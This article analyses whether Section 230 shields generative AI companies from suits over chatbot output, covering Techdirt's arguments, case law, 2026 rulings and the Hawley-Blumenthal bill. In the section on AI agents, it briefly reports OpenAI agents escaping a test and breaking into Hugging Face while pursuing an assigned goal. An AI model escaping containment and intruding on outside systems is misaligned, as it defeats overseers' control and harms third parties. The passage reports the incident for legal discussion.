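# Techdirt on Section 230, generative AI and lawsuits over chatbot outputs

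## How Section 230 works and why Techdirt defends it

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a 1996 US law that protects websites and other online services from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. Someone defamed on a forum can sue the person who wrote the post, but usually not the forum. Congress wrote the law with message boards and early internet providers in mind. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawyers have disagreed about whether it also protects companies whose software writes the text.

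Techdirt, a news and opinion site about technology policy, has argued since 2023 that Section 230 should protect generative AI tools. Mike Masnick founded the site in the 1990s and edits it, and also runs the Copia Institute, a think tank on the same subjects. He wrote several of the site's main pieces on AI liability, and Glyn Moody, a journalist who contributes regularly, has also written on the subject. *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* makes the site's fullest legal argument. Jess Miers wrote it as a guest while working at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, and a reader complained in the comments that the article did not disclose the affiliation. Masnick has called Miers's argument convincing, but Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, reject her argument.

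### The text and the tests

Congress passed Section 230 to undo a few court decisions. In the best known, from 1995, a New York judge held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that removed some offensive posts could thus become liable for the ones it missed, which made it safer to remove nothing. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen gives this account of the law's origins in the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, and most of the relevant cases come from it.

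The protection comes from one sentence, subsection (c)(1), which forbids courts to treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" (a website, app or similar service) as "the publisher or speaker" of material that came from "another information content provider". The U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the material. A company can be both a service provider and a content provider, so a newspaper's website is protected for its readers' comments but not for its own articles. Because of the words "in part", a company can also lose protection for something it made jointly with a user.

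Congress expected protected services to process content with software. The statute's definitions cover providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or translate or reorganize it. Congress also excluded some kinds of law from Section 230, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law, so Section 230 does not protect an AI company in a copyright suit.

To decide whether the shield applies, courts commonly use a three-part test that Miers takes from *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, a Ninth Circuit case of 2009. The defendant has protection if:

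1. it is an interactive computer service;
2. the plaintiff's claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the content; and
3. the claim derives from content that the defendant did not create.

Cecilia Barnes sued Yahoo! because it had not removed fraudulent profiles of her that her ex-boyfriend had posted. According to *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc*, a summary by Public Citizen, a consumer group that filed a brief in the case, the court held that Section 230 barred her claim over this failure. Deciding what to take down is a publisher's job, and the ex-boyfriend had written the profiles. But Yahoo! had also promised Barnes that it would remove them, and the court let her sue over the broken promise because that claim did not depend on treating the company as a publisher.

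Defendants seldom have trouble with the first part of the test. The third part is the hard one for AI, and the leading guide to it is a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a website for finding roommates. The site made every subscriber answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children by choosing from drop-down menus. A fair-housing group sued, alleging that this broke housing discrimination laws. The site also had an open comment box, where some users wrote discriminatory things. The Ninth Circuit denied Roommates.com protection for the menus because the company had written the possible answers and required users to pick one. It upheld protection for the comment box because the company had neither asked for nor encouraged anything unlawful there.

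Lawyers call the rule behind this split "material contribution". A service does not become a co-creator of someone else's words by arranging, trimming or displaying them; it must have contributed to whatever makes them unlawful. Miers quotes a later case, *Kimzey v. Yelp*, in which the court distinguished the steps needed to display content from "responsibility for what makes the displayed content illegal or actionable". The test works well enough when a service has handled words that a user wrote, but it is harder to apply when the user typed a question and the service supplied every word of the reply.

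### The procedural shortcut

Masnick defends Section 230 mostly because it ends weak lawsuits early. In Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, which attacks a Senate bill to withdraw the law's protection from AI companies, he called Section 230 "just a procedural fast pass to get frivolous cases tossed out". On this view, most suits against a service over other people's words would eventually fail anyway, on First Amendment or other grounds, and the plaintiff can still sue whoever wrote the words.

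Masnick uses a weak lawsuit as an example to show the difference Section 230 makes. Someone runs a Google search and finds an automatic summary that they consider defamatory, though Google's software was only meant to condense what others had written. With Section 230, Google files a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at the start because the claim would fail even if every alleged fact were true. The motion is fairly simple to write, and if the judge grants it, nobody has to hand over any documents.

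Without Section 230, Google can still argue that it lacked the knowledge that defamation requires, since an algorithm could not know whether the summary was true. But that argument is more complicated, and a judge may not accept it on the complaint alone. If the judge doesn't, the case goes to discovery, in which each side must produce documents and answer questions under oath. Google can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the evidence gathered. If the judge finds a real dispute about the facts, the case goes to trial. Masnick expects Google to win in the end and doubts that the expense would matter to a company with "buildings full of lawyers", but it would matter to nearly every AI startup.

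The prediction that Google wins is a little too strong. American defamation law requires public figures to prove knowing or reckless falsehood, but a private person can usually succeed by showing carelessness. A company that kept publishing summaries after learning that its software often garbled them might well lose on that ground. The point about cost still holds, since a case that either side has a fair chance of winning is even more expensive to fight.

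Roommates.com is Masnick's best real example. After it lost Section 230 protection for its menus, the company spent four more years in court and, by Masnick's account, many millions of dollars before it won. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2012 that the housing laws did not apply to a person's choice of roommate, so the menus had been legal all along.

The expense also affects people who never go to court, because a small forum that cannot afford a year of discovery will delete a post as soon as somebody threatens to sue, whether or not the threat has merit. Cope (2026) makes this argument in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and adds that some services would filter posts in advance or stop hosting speech. Section 230 protects community message boards and people who forward emails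 as well as Meta.

But the shortcut applies to serious cases as well as frivolous ones. The *Barnes* test depends on who made the content and what role the claim assigns to the service, not on how badly the plaintiff suffered or how careless the company was. Barnes had a serious grievance, but Section 230 still barred her main claim. Masnick's example is persuasive partly because he chose a suit that deserved to fail.

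Discovery, which Masnick calls "wasteful", also has uses. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that has backed plaintiffs against Meta, points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that discovery forces companies to release internal documents about their policies and practices. A plaintiff who suspects that a company knew its product was dangerous often has no other way to prove it. Early dismissal saves blameless companies from large legal bills, but it also lets culpable ones avoid releasing those documents.

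### The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 2026

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit made the shortcut less dependable. The case arose from thousands of lawsuits by state attorneys general, school districts and individuals, who allege that Facebook, Instagram and other platforms encourage addictive use and fail to protect children. Meta moved to dismiss many of the claims under Section 230. The trial judge ruled that the law barred some of them and let the rest proceed. Meta, joined by TikTok, appealed immediately.

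Ordinarily a party can appeal only once, after the final judgment. A narrow exception covers rulings that settle a disputed question conclusively, that are separate from the merits of the case, and that an appeals court could not effectively correct later. Meta's argument depended mainly on the last condition, and so on whether Section 230 gives immunity from suit or a defense to liability. Immunity from suit, which government officials have in some circumstances, is a right not to go through the case at all, so a trial destroys it. A defense to liability is a reason the defendant should not lose, and an appeals court can still give effect to it after a trial. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and dismissed the appeal.

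Meta's best textual argument came from subsection (e)(3), which says of conflicting state laws that "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed". Meta argued that if the first half protected only against liability, the second half would add nothing. Nguyen, writing for three judges, answered that "cause of action" may cover suits for court orders instead of money, and that Congress sometimes repeats itself to be safe. Nguyen also observed that Congress can grant immunity from suit in plain terms when it wants to. One antitrust statute confers "the right not to bear the cost, burden, and risk of discovery", but Section 230 has no such words.

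Masnick replied two days later in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). Nguyen had noted that the "cause of action" sentence was missing from the House bill and was added among "minor modifications" when the two chambers reconciled their texts, which made it an unlikely place for a major new immunity. Masnick cites Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a book on the history of Section 230 and maintains that the negotiators added the sentence deliberately to prevent litigation. Masnick also objects that judges had for decades described the law as an immunity from suit. The Fourth Circuit did so explicitly in *Nemet*, and in *Roommates* Judge Alex Kozinski warned against leaving websites to "death by ten thousand duck-bites", meaning a long series of suits that each cost money to fight.

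The *Roommates* decision is awkward for the panel because a larger bench of the same court wrote there that the law must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles" as well as from final liability. EFF complains that the panel did not discuss the case. Nguyen cites it several times but never addresses that line. However, the *Roommates* judges were not deciding when a company may appeal, and Masnick concedes that none of the earlier decisions squarely held that a company can appeal immediately after losing on Section 230. The only other appeals court to decide the question, the Tenth Circuit in 2016, reached the same conclusion as Nguyen. Masnick and Kosseff have the better account of what Congress wanted, but the panel's position is stronger on the narrower question of appeals, because the Supreme Court has asked for an explicit guarantee against trial before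 it will allow this kind of exception.

Masnick's headline goes too far, because a service can still move to dismiss under Section 230 and a judge can still grant the motion, as the trial judge in these cases did for some of the claims. Meta lost the chance to appeal a denial immediately, but companies in the Ninth Circuit probably never had a firm right to do so. The court had already dismissed one such appeal in 2023, though the company there had not invoked the exception.

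The same court once came much closer to ending early dismissal under Section 230. In the first version of *Barnes*, in May 2009, the judges remarked that a defendant could not raise Section 230 on a motion to dismiss. Yahoo! (2009) petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that this part of the opinion conflicted with settled law. A month later the judges removed it, with the instruction "Delete Part II" in the Ninth Circuit's amended *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc* (2009). Had the passage stood, the early dismissal in Masnick's Google example would have been much harder to get. The 2026 ruling still lets defendants seek early dismissal but takes away a second chance at it.

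Losing the second chance still mattered, because by Masnick's count more than 3,000 suits can now go forward. The panel also denied Meta's request to halt a trial that, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026), was due to start that week. A company can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but the judge refused when Meta tried that in one group of these cases.

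The ruling matters most where the law is unsettled. The trial judge doubted that some of the claims against Meta could survive Section 230, yet let them proceed "for now" because the law was "in some flux". It is also unsettled whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, and many AI companies have their headquarters in California. A startup there with a sound Section 230 defense could fail to persuade one trial judge and have to pay for discovery and a trial before any appeals court considered the defense.

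## Whether a chatbot's answer is someone else's content

Section 230 protects a company from claims over information that someone else provided. A company that runs a chatbot therefore has to say who else provided the chatbot's answer. It can name either the user who typed the question or the many people who wrote the text on which the company trained its model. If the company is responsible for the answer even "in part", the statute does not protect it.

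The dispute concerns the company whose model generates the text, not a site where somebody later posts it. One witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that AI companies should have no protection for their systems' output, but accepted that a platform hosting a user's AI-written post may still be protected.

### The case against coverage

Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar who now heads AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, based his argument in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023) on the words "in part". He found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a language model plays no part in developing the text it drafts for a user. Twitter, by contrast, does not draft its users' tweets, and most search results only point to existing pages. Perault thought a court might still apply Section 230 if a company used a model only to rank search results or highlight passages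 in them.

Perault didn't welcome the result. He expected companies to restrict their products and startups to stay out of the market, and he considered adding a sentence to the law saying that a language model is not an information content provider when it answers a query. He thought this too generous and preferred a separate law giving narrow immunity for two years while researchers gathered evidence. Jess Miers believes the statute already means something very close to the sentence he rejected.

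In the week Perault's article appeared, the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about whether Section 230 covers recommendations of other people's content. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that Section 230 does not protect such material. Those verbs come from the statute's list of what protected software may do. But he added "Let's assume that's right" and used the point only as a premise for a question about recommendations. The Court later sent the case back without interpreting Section 230.

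Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, sided with Perault. In a statement that Masnick quotes in Techdirt, Cox said that a protected service "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content". In Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023), the interviewer asked him about a case in which ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor of sexually harassing a student and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Cox replied that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that". According to *AI chatbots won’t enjoy tech’s legal shield, Section 230 authors say*, Wyden said that the question "isn't a particularly close call" and that the law has nothing to do with shielding companies from "the consequences of their own actions and products". In a joint article, Wyden and Cox (2023) wrote that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition,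 create content".

Their view carries limited legal weight, because judges interpret the text Congress passed and give little credit to what its authors say decades later. Cox's version is also stricter than the case law. He would deny protection to a service that contributed to the content at all, whereas courts ask whether it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Google, for example, contributes something to every search result when it decides which words to show.

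### Miers's reply

Miers answered Perault in Techdirt in March 2023. She first argues that the user is the content provider, because ChatGPT writes nothing until a user prompts it. She compares ChatGPT to the open comment box on Roommates.com. OpenAI does not invite unlawful requests, just as Roommates.com did not invite unlawful comments in that box. OpenAI has also built ChatGPT to refuse many unlawful requests.

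Miers describes ChatGPT's output as "entirely composed of third-party information scraped from the web", which the software rearranges to suit the question. She thinks courts have already approved that kind of rearrangement in cases about search engines.

Miers's best precedent is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, which the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, decided in 2016. Google shows a short extract, or snippet, under each search result. One snippet ran together two neighboring entries on a page of Texas court records, so Colin O'Kroley's name appeared beside a child-indecency case unrelated to him. The court held that Section 230 protected Google. This helps her more than an ordinary snippet case would, because Google's software created the false impression by the way it cut the page. But every word in the snippet was on the page, and the court described Google as "reproducing" the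 text.

*Obado v. Magedson* extended the protection to autocomplete search suggestions. The plaintiff complained that a search engine suggested terms linking his name with crime. The court reasoned that a suggestion shows only that "other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name" with those terms. That reasoning depends on other people having made the connection first.

The last step concerns neutrality. The *Roommates* court wrote that a site which neither encourages nor requires illegal content "will be immune", and it distinguished Roommates.com from ordinary search engines. Miers puts ChatGPT in the same class as the search engines. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written at length on libel by AI, replies that the court was describing sites that republish what users enter, not software that writes a new accusation.

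Miers concedes that a company that hard-coded unlawful answers into its chatbot would probably lose protection. She also accepts that courts have let some claims over dangerous product design proceed despite Section 230. A Fourth Circuit decision, *Henderson v. Public Data*, could hurt AI companies too, she acknowledges, by narrowing protection to "traditional editorial functions". She expects defendants to face "an uphill battle".

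In the comments under the article, a reader asked Miers what would happen if a model applied a pattern from one subject to another and reached a conclusion that nobody had published. She conceded that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and said the better argument is that the user who writes the prompt creates the content. She wrote "who knows" about what happens once an AI acts without any human prompting.

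The argument from the prompt works when the user supplies the falsehood. Someone who tells a chatbot to write a fake news report about a neighbor stealing cars has made up the accusation, and the chatbot has only written it up as news. But most people who receive a false answer only asked a question, and the software added the falsehood.

### An accurate summary and an invented accusation

Masnick, who sides with Miers, asked in Techdirt in June 2023 where Section 230's protection stops if it covers Google's search summaries. He compared Google, which copies a large amount of web content and produces a summary in response to a search, with a chatbot, which is built on a similar amount of content and produces something longer and freer in response to a prompt.

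Suppose a web page falsely reports that a dentist lost her license, and a chatbot accurately repeats the claim when a user asks about her. The falsehood came from the page's author, whom the dentist can sue. Even Volokh allows, in a footnote to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, that an AI program that merely restates or summarizes its source accurately "may still be immune".

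Other critics would concede less to the company. Perault argued that summarizing search results helps make a model a content provider. *Sorry Sydney*, an article by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, compares AI companies to someone who watches conspiracy videos on YouTube and then makes a new video repeating the claims. That person is liable for the new video and cannot blame YouTube. Volokh's concession fits the statute better, because the statute lets protected services "digest" content, which means summarizing it.

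Suppose the chatbot says the dentist has been to prison for fraud, and the claim appears on no web page. The user only asked about her, and nobody whose writing went into the training data made the accusation. Miers can point out that each word came from somebody else, but as Volokh notes, so does nearly every word that people use. Someone who took each word of a libel from a different web page would still be its author. Public Knowledge adds that even if the user, the company and the writers of the training data created the answer together, the company would lose its protection because it was one of the creators.

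The invented accusation also undermines the usual defense of Section 230, that an injured person can still sue whoever wrote the words. Volokh points out that if the law protected the AI company here, the dentist could not sue anyone.

Masnick answers that people remain "in the loop", because a user writes the prompt and somebody has to publish the result before it spreads. He was thinking of a case in which ChatGPT invented an accusation that only one reporter saw, and the reporter seemed to realize it was false. If nobody believes a false answer, it is fair to ask whether it did any harm.

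But false output can do harm even if its readers never publish it, because people act on what they read. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 because an AI Overview, the generated summary above Google's search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River for deceptive practices. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the complaint alleges that none of the cited sources supported the statement and that customers canceled contracts after it appeared. Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million.

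A reasonable answer to Masnick's question is that a company should keep its protection when the harmful claim was already in the source and lose it when the software added the claim. EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) describes a similar range, from harmful content the user generated, where the company is protected, to content the company materially contributed to, with a "grey area" between. *O'Kroley* shows how hard it can be to tell whether software added a claim, since Google's software created the false impression without adding a word.

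This line would disappoint Masnick, because he wants Section 230 mainly as a way to end weak cases early. To apply the line, a judge must compare the chatbot's answer with its sources, which is easy enough for a search summary with three links underneath it but very hard for an answer that a model produced from its training data. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the alleged facts as true, so a plaintiff who plausibly alleges that the accusation appeared nowhere before the chatbot made it would usually get past Section 230 and into discovery.

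### What courts have decided

In November 2025, OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defenses to a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Listing a defense preserves it but does not by itself require a judge to rule on it.

As of December 2026, no American court appears to have settled whose speech a chatbot's output is. The law firm Morrison Foerster had treated the question as open in May. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) surveyed the early cases in April and found that courts had mostly decided them under ordinary negligence, product liability and defamation law, without discussing Section 230. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that courts had already rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots, but the leading decisions don't support so broad a claim.

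*Walters v. OpenAI*, the defamation case Masnick discussed in 2023, ended without deciding whether a chatbot's answer is someone else's content. In May 2025 a Georgia judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, finding that its warnings meant no reasonable reader would take the output as fact and that its work to reduce errors showed it had not been careless. The result fits Masnick's prediction that AI companies would win such cases only after a long fight, as OpenAI won after nearly two years.

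Google has done worse so far. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck pursue a claim that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, had spread false sexual assault accusations against him. According to Claims Journal (2026), Judge Meghan Adams said the case might eventually raise new questions about AI, but that ordinary defamation precedents governed this stage.

The closest American ruling on Section 230 concerns an advertising tool. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors lost money on a Chinese penny stock after scammers used Facebook and Instagram ads to draw them into WhatsApp groups. The investors alleged that the scammers had made the ads with Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that uses generative AI to write and vary ads. In March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

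The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of Seeborg's order. He relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked the tool for an ad offering 10 percent weekly returns. The tool produced lines the journalist had not written, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such things "without the inspiration from the scammers", but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

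This weakens Miers's case, because the prompt argument should be strongest when the users are swindlers asking for fraudulent ads. Seeborg treated them as creators and still found it plausible that Meta was one too. On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar suit over ads that Meta had only promoted with its algorithms. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, covers both rulings in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). He suggests that *Bouck* could mean Section 230 covers a model's output when it repeats existing material word for word, but not when it contains something new.

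Yet *Bouck* is weak authority. Seeborg assumed that the investors' allegations were true, and his ruling doesn't bind other judges. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, call his treatment of Meta as the creator "unprecedented". Like Miers, they argue that the output depends on what the user enters, and add that the tool works the same way whether or not the user is a crook. In June Seeborg dismissed the case anyway, because the investors' argument that Meta had helped write the false ads had turned their suit into a claim about false statements in a stock sale. A federal securities law bars plaintiffs from bringing such claims as class actions under state law.

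A German court went further in 2026, when the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had made about two local publishers. The overviews had confused the publishers with other companies and linked them to scams and subscription traps. One began by affirming that a publisher was "known for dubious business practices". Glyn Moody writes in Techdirt, drawing on a report by the news site The Decoder, that the court called the claims "the defendant's own statements" because none of the linked sources made the connection. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court did not think that was their responsibility.

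The mistake resembles the one in *O'Kroley*, where Google's software also joined two unrelated records, but in Munich the software wrote the accusation in its own sentences. The court applied German law rather than Section 230, so its ruling does not bind anyone in the United States. But Volokh wrote in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that an American analysis would probably be similar in many ways, except that the publishers would have found it harder to get an injunction. Google said it would appeal.

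Moody did not repeat Miers's argument or say that the court was wrong. He warned that Google might have to withdraw AI Overviews from Germany, and that chatbot companies might leave any country that followed the ruling, since they have no product without generated answers. He also quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who is content to see companies abandon AI services they will not take responsibility for. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) called the ruling "the accountability we need".

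### Systems that act with little prompting

Miers wrote in 2023 that the technology was not sophisticated enough to work outside human guidance. Companies now sell agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps after a single instruction. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered one such agent in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which Masnick covered in Techdirt. Perplexity's browser has an agent that can, for example, buy toilet paper on Amazon for a user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, Perplexity did not, and a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop under the federal law against hacking.

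The Ninth Circuit rejected that order. The hacking law punishes "whoever" deliberately enters a computer without permission, and the judges held that the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Masnick reads the decision to mean that the user who sends the agent shopping, rather than the company that built it, enters Amazon's computers.

The judges' reasoning is relevant to Section 230, although the case did not involve it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, has asked whether a chatbot could itself count as the other "information content provider", which would protect its maker. That is harder to argue if the software is only a tool. The ruling is more useful to Miers on the role of the user, since the judges focused on the person who gave the instruction rather than on the software.

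It helps her less than it first seems to. The judges had to identify the one person who entered Amazon's site, whereas Section 230 allows for several creators and protects none of them. A user's instruction also determines less of the result as agents do more on their own. Suppose a user tells an agent to compare local builders and publish a review, and the agent invents a fraud conviction for one of them. The user chose the topic and asked for publication but did not supply the false claim.

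Masnick's article also discusses how OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He says that no human decided to break in, but that the agents were pursuing a goal they had been given, and that the hard part is "figuring out which person" is responsible. If agents in such a test published a libel, OpenAI could not use Miers's best argument, because the company would have written the prompt itself.

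## The Senate bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection

On June 14, 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act to settle by statute whether Section 230 covers chatbots. Masnick attacked the bill in Techdirt the next day.

### What the bill would have changed

The two-page U.S. Senate bill, *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934*, would add one exception and one definition to the law. Under the exception, Section 230 would no longer block a civil claim or criminal charge against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. The exception covers both state and federal law. The definition covers any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio,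 and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides.

For such claims, the bill would have removed the protection in subsection (c)(1), the sentence about publishers and speakers. It kept subsection (c)(2)(A), which protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. It also kept users' protection, since the exception applied only to providers. The bill created no new right to sue, so anyone harmed by AI output would still have had to prove defamation, negligence or some other existing wrong.

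The sponsors' main example was deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), said companies "complicit in this process" should answer for it in court. Hawley did not want Congress to repeat the mistakes he thought it had made with social media, and Blumenthal wanted AI companies to take responsibility for their decisions when developing products.

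Deepfakes suit the sponsors' case because the law on them is uncertain. Someone who asks an image generator for a naked picture of a classmate has chosen both the victim and the harm, which helps the company if courts treat the user who writes the prompt as the creator. But the company's software makes the whole picture. A court could rule either way on whether Section 230 protects the company, and the bill would have settled the question by denying that protection.

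### Masnick's objections

Masnick's best objection was that the bill covered far more than chatbots. He predicted in Techdirt that companies would soon build AI into almost everything, and that a social network might lose its protection just for helping users write better posts. The law firm Proskauer also thought the wording could cover any service with generative AI built in, and suggested that the drafters may not have intended this.

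The scope of the exception depends largely on the word "involves". Suppose a user writes a libelous post by hand on a site that also offers an AI grammar checker. If the checker had no part in the post, a judge could easily hold that the exception doesn't apply to a claim over it. If the checker corrected the user's spelling, the site's conduct arguably does involve generative AI. Under the material contribution test, the site would keep its protection because the correction did nothing to make the post libelous. The sponsors could have avoided the problem by limiting the exception to cases where the service's own AI supplied the unlawful part.

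The same fault affects Masnick's example of a defamatory search summary. The bill's definition depends on what a system can do rather than what it did in a given case. It probably would not have covered older software that only copies extracts from web pages, but it would have covered a system able to write new sentences, even when that system only quoted. The bill would have most clearly affected such a system's accurate summaries of false reports, for which Google has a good claim to protection today and would have had none. It would have changed little when the system invents the accusation, because Google probably has no protection in that case now.

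Masnick also argued that the bill undermined its sponsors' case, because no one would need to write it if Section 230 did not already cover AI companies. But legislators often write bills to settle a doubt, and Hawley's office said that this one would "clarify" the law. The sponsors were inconsistent, since the bill's formal title refers to waiving immunity and the press release to a clause that "strips" it, as if AI companies already had some. Still, the words two senators chose in 2023 are poor evidence of what Congress enacted in 1996.

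A better version of the argument starts from Wyden and Cox's view that the law never covered chatbots. If they are right, the part of the bill aimed at chatbots would only have removed a doubt. The bill's main practical effect would have been on services that host other people's content and also use AI, which it was not supposed to target.

His warning about fiction is much weaker. Masnick wrote that without Section 230 it would be "way too risky" for an AI tool to offer to write any. Publishers of printed novels have never had Section 230 protection, but they can still publish fiction because a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably take it as fact about a real person. A chatbot's story about dragons would therefore pose no danger to an AI company, while a realistic story about a named neighbor's crimes would pose some, as it would for a novelist.

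Masnick would place liability on whoever prompts a falsehood and whoever spreads it. He later cited writers at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who deliberately got ChatGPT to defame the actor Tony Danza. It would be odd to hold OpenAI liable for that. But Section 230 also protects users who pass on other people's words online. If a chatbot's answer consists of other people's words from the training data, a user who asks an innocent question and reposts the false answer has the same protection as the company, and the injured person could sue neither of them.

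### Two lawsuits without Section 230

*Walters v. OpenAI* began in May 2023, when Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI even though Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

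Techdirt's *OpenAI Sued For Defamation Over ChatGPT ‘Hallucination’* covered the complaint that June. It found "literally no harm done at all" and doubted that the case should get very far. The legal news site Above the Law republished the article. According to a filing in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), a federal court denied one motion to dismiss and sent the case back to Georgia, where OpenAI filed another. Judge Tracie Cason denied the second motion in January 2024, in a single-page order that Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* describes as giving little explanation. OpenAI filed its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) that November, and Cason ruled for the company in May 2025.

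By then OpenAI had used at least six lawyers from three firms, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Cason found, among other things, that Riehl had not believed the output. Walters had also admitted under oath at his deposition that he had suffered no actual damages. Discovery therefore produced one of the facts that ended the case.

Cason also rejected the idea that a company is negligent merely because it knows its model can make mistakes. Under that rule, OpenAI could not operate ChatGPT at all, however careful it was. The ruling partly answers Masnick's question about how developers could train a tool never to get anything wrong, since at least this Georgia court did not require them to.

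Cason did not rely on Section 230, which probably would not have helped OpenAI. Goldman told MediaPost, in *ChatGPT Hallucination Leads To Libel Lawsuit* (2023), that the law would not protect OpenAI if ChatGPT had simply made something up. So the Senate bill probably would have made no difference to the case.

Robby Starbuck first complained to Google in 2023, when Bard linked him to a white supremacist. His suit against the company, which survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026, concerns 22 later statements, which Adams (2026) lists in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. They date from August to October 2025, after Google had merged Bard into its newer AI tool, Gemini. They include accusations of rape and of abusing an ex-wife who does not exist, and a claim that he was convicted of assault. Starbuck wants $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims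 in second tech lawsuit*. A Google spokesperson replied that the claims mostly concerned Bard errors the company had addressed in 2023, but the 22 statements were made in 2025.

Google asked Adams to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements, had not shown "actual malice" (knowing or reckless falsehood), and had not properly alleged damages. It did not rely on Section 230. That doesn't prove the defense would fail, and Google may still try it, but a company that expected Section 230 to end the case early would have had good reason to raise it here.

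The ruling supports Masnick on how easily a defamation suit can reach discovery. Delaware requires only that success be conceivable. Starbuck's evidence that other people saw the statements included a chatbot response that 2,843,917 users had received false information about him. Google objected that he was calling the chatbot unreliable while relying on its output. Adams answered that this output might be true. Adams also let him use the chatbot's "admission" that Google had deliberately designed it to damage political opponents, a theory Adams called "sensational". A startup without Google's money might settle rather than pay to disprove false output from its chatbot.

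Masnick's example assumes that Google had "no knowledge at all" that its summary was false, but Starbuck says he sent two written warnings to Google's legal department before the 22 statements appeared. If he can prove that the people responsible knew of the problem and ignored it, Google can't defend itself by saying that an algorithm knows nothing. Adams treated the warnings as one difference between this case and *Walters*. Starbuck's case can now go to discovery.

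### How the bill failed

The Senate referred Hawley's bill to its Commerce Committee, and ProPublica's *S.1993* lists no committee action after that. In December 2023 Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects.

Masnick heard about the plan and published a second warning on December 6, reprinted by Above the Law as *Even If You Hate Both AI And Section 230* (2023). He now argued that the bill would strip protection from "any company that offers AI in its products". In one of his examples, somebody posts a libel on Facebook with an unrelated AI image, and the victim can sue Meta. Here he overlooked that the bill's exception applied only if the service itself had used or provided the AI. An image from another company's tool would not have counted.

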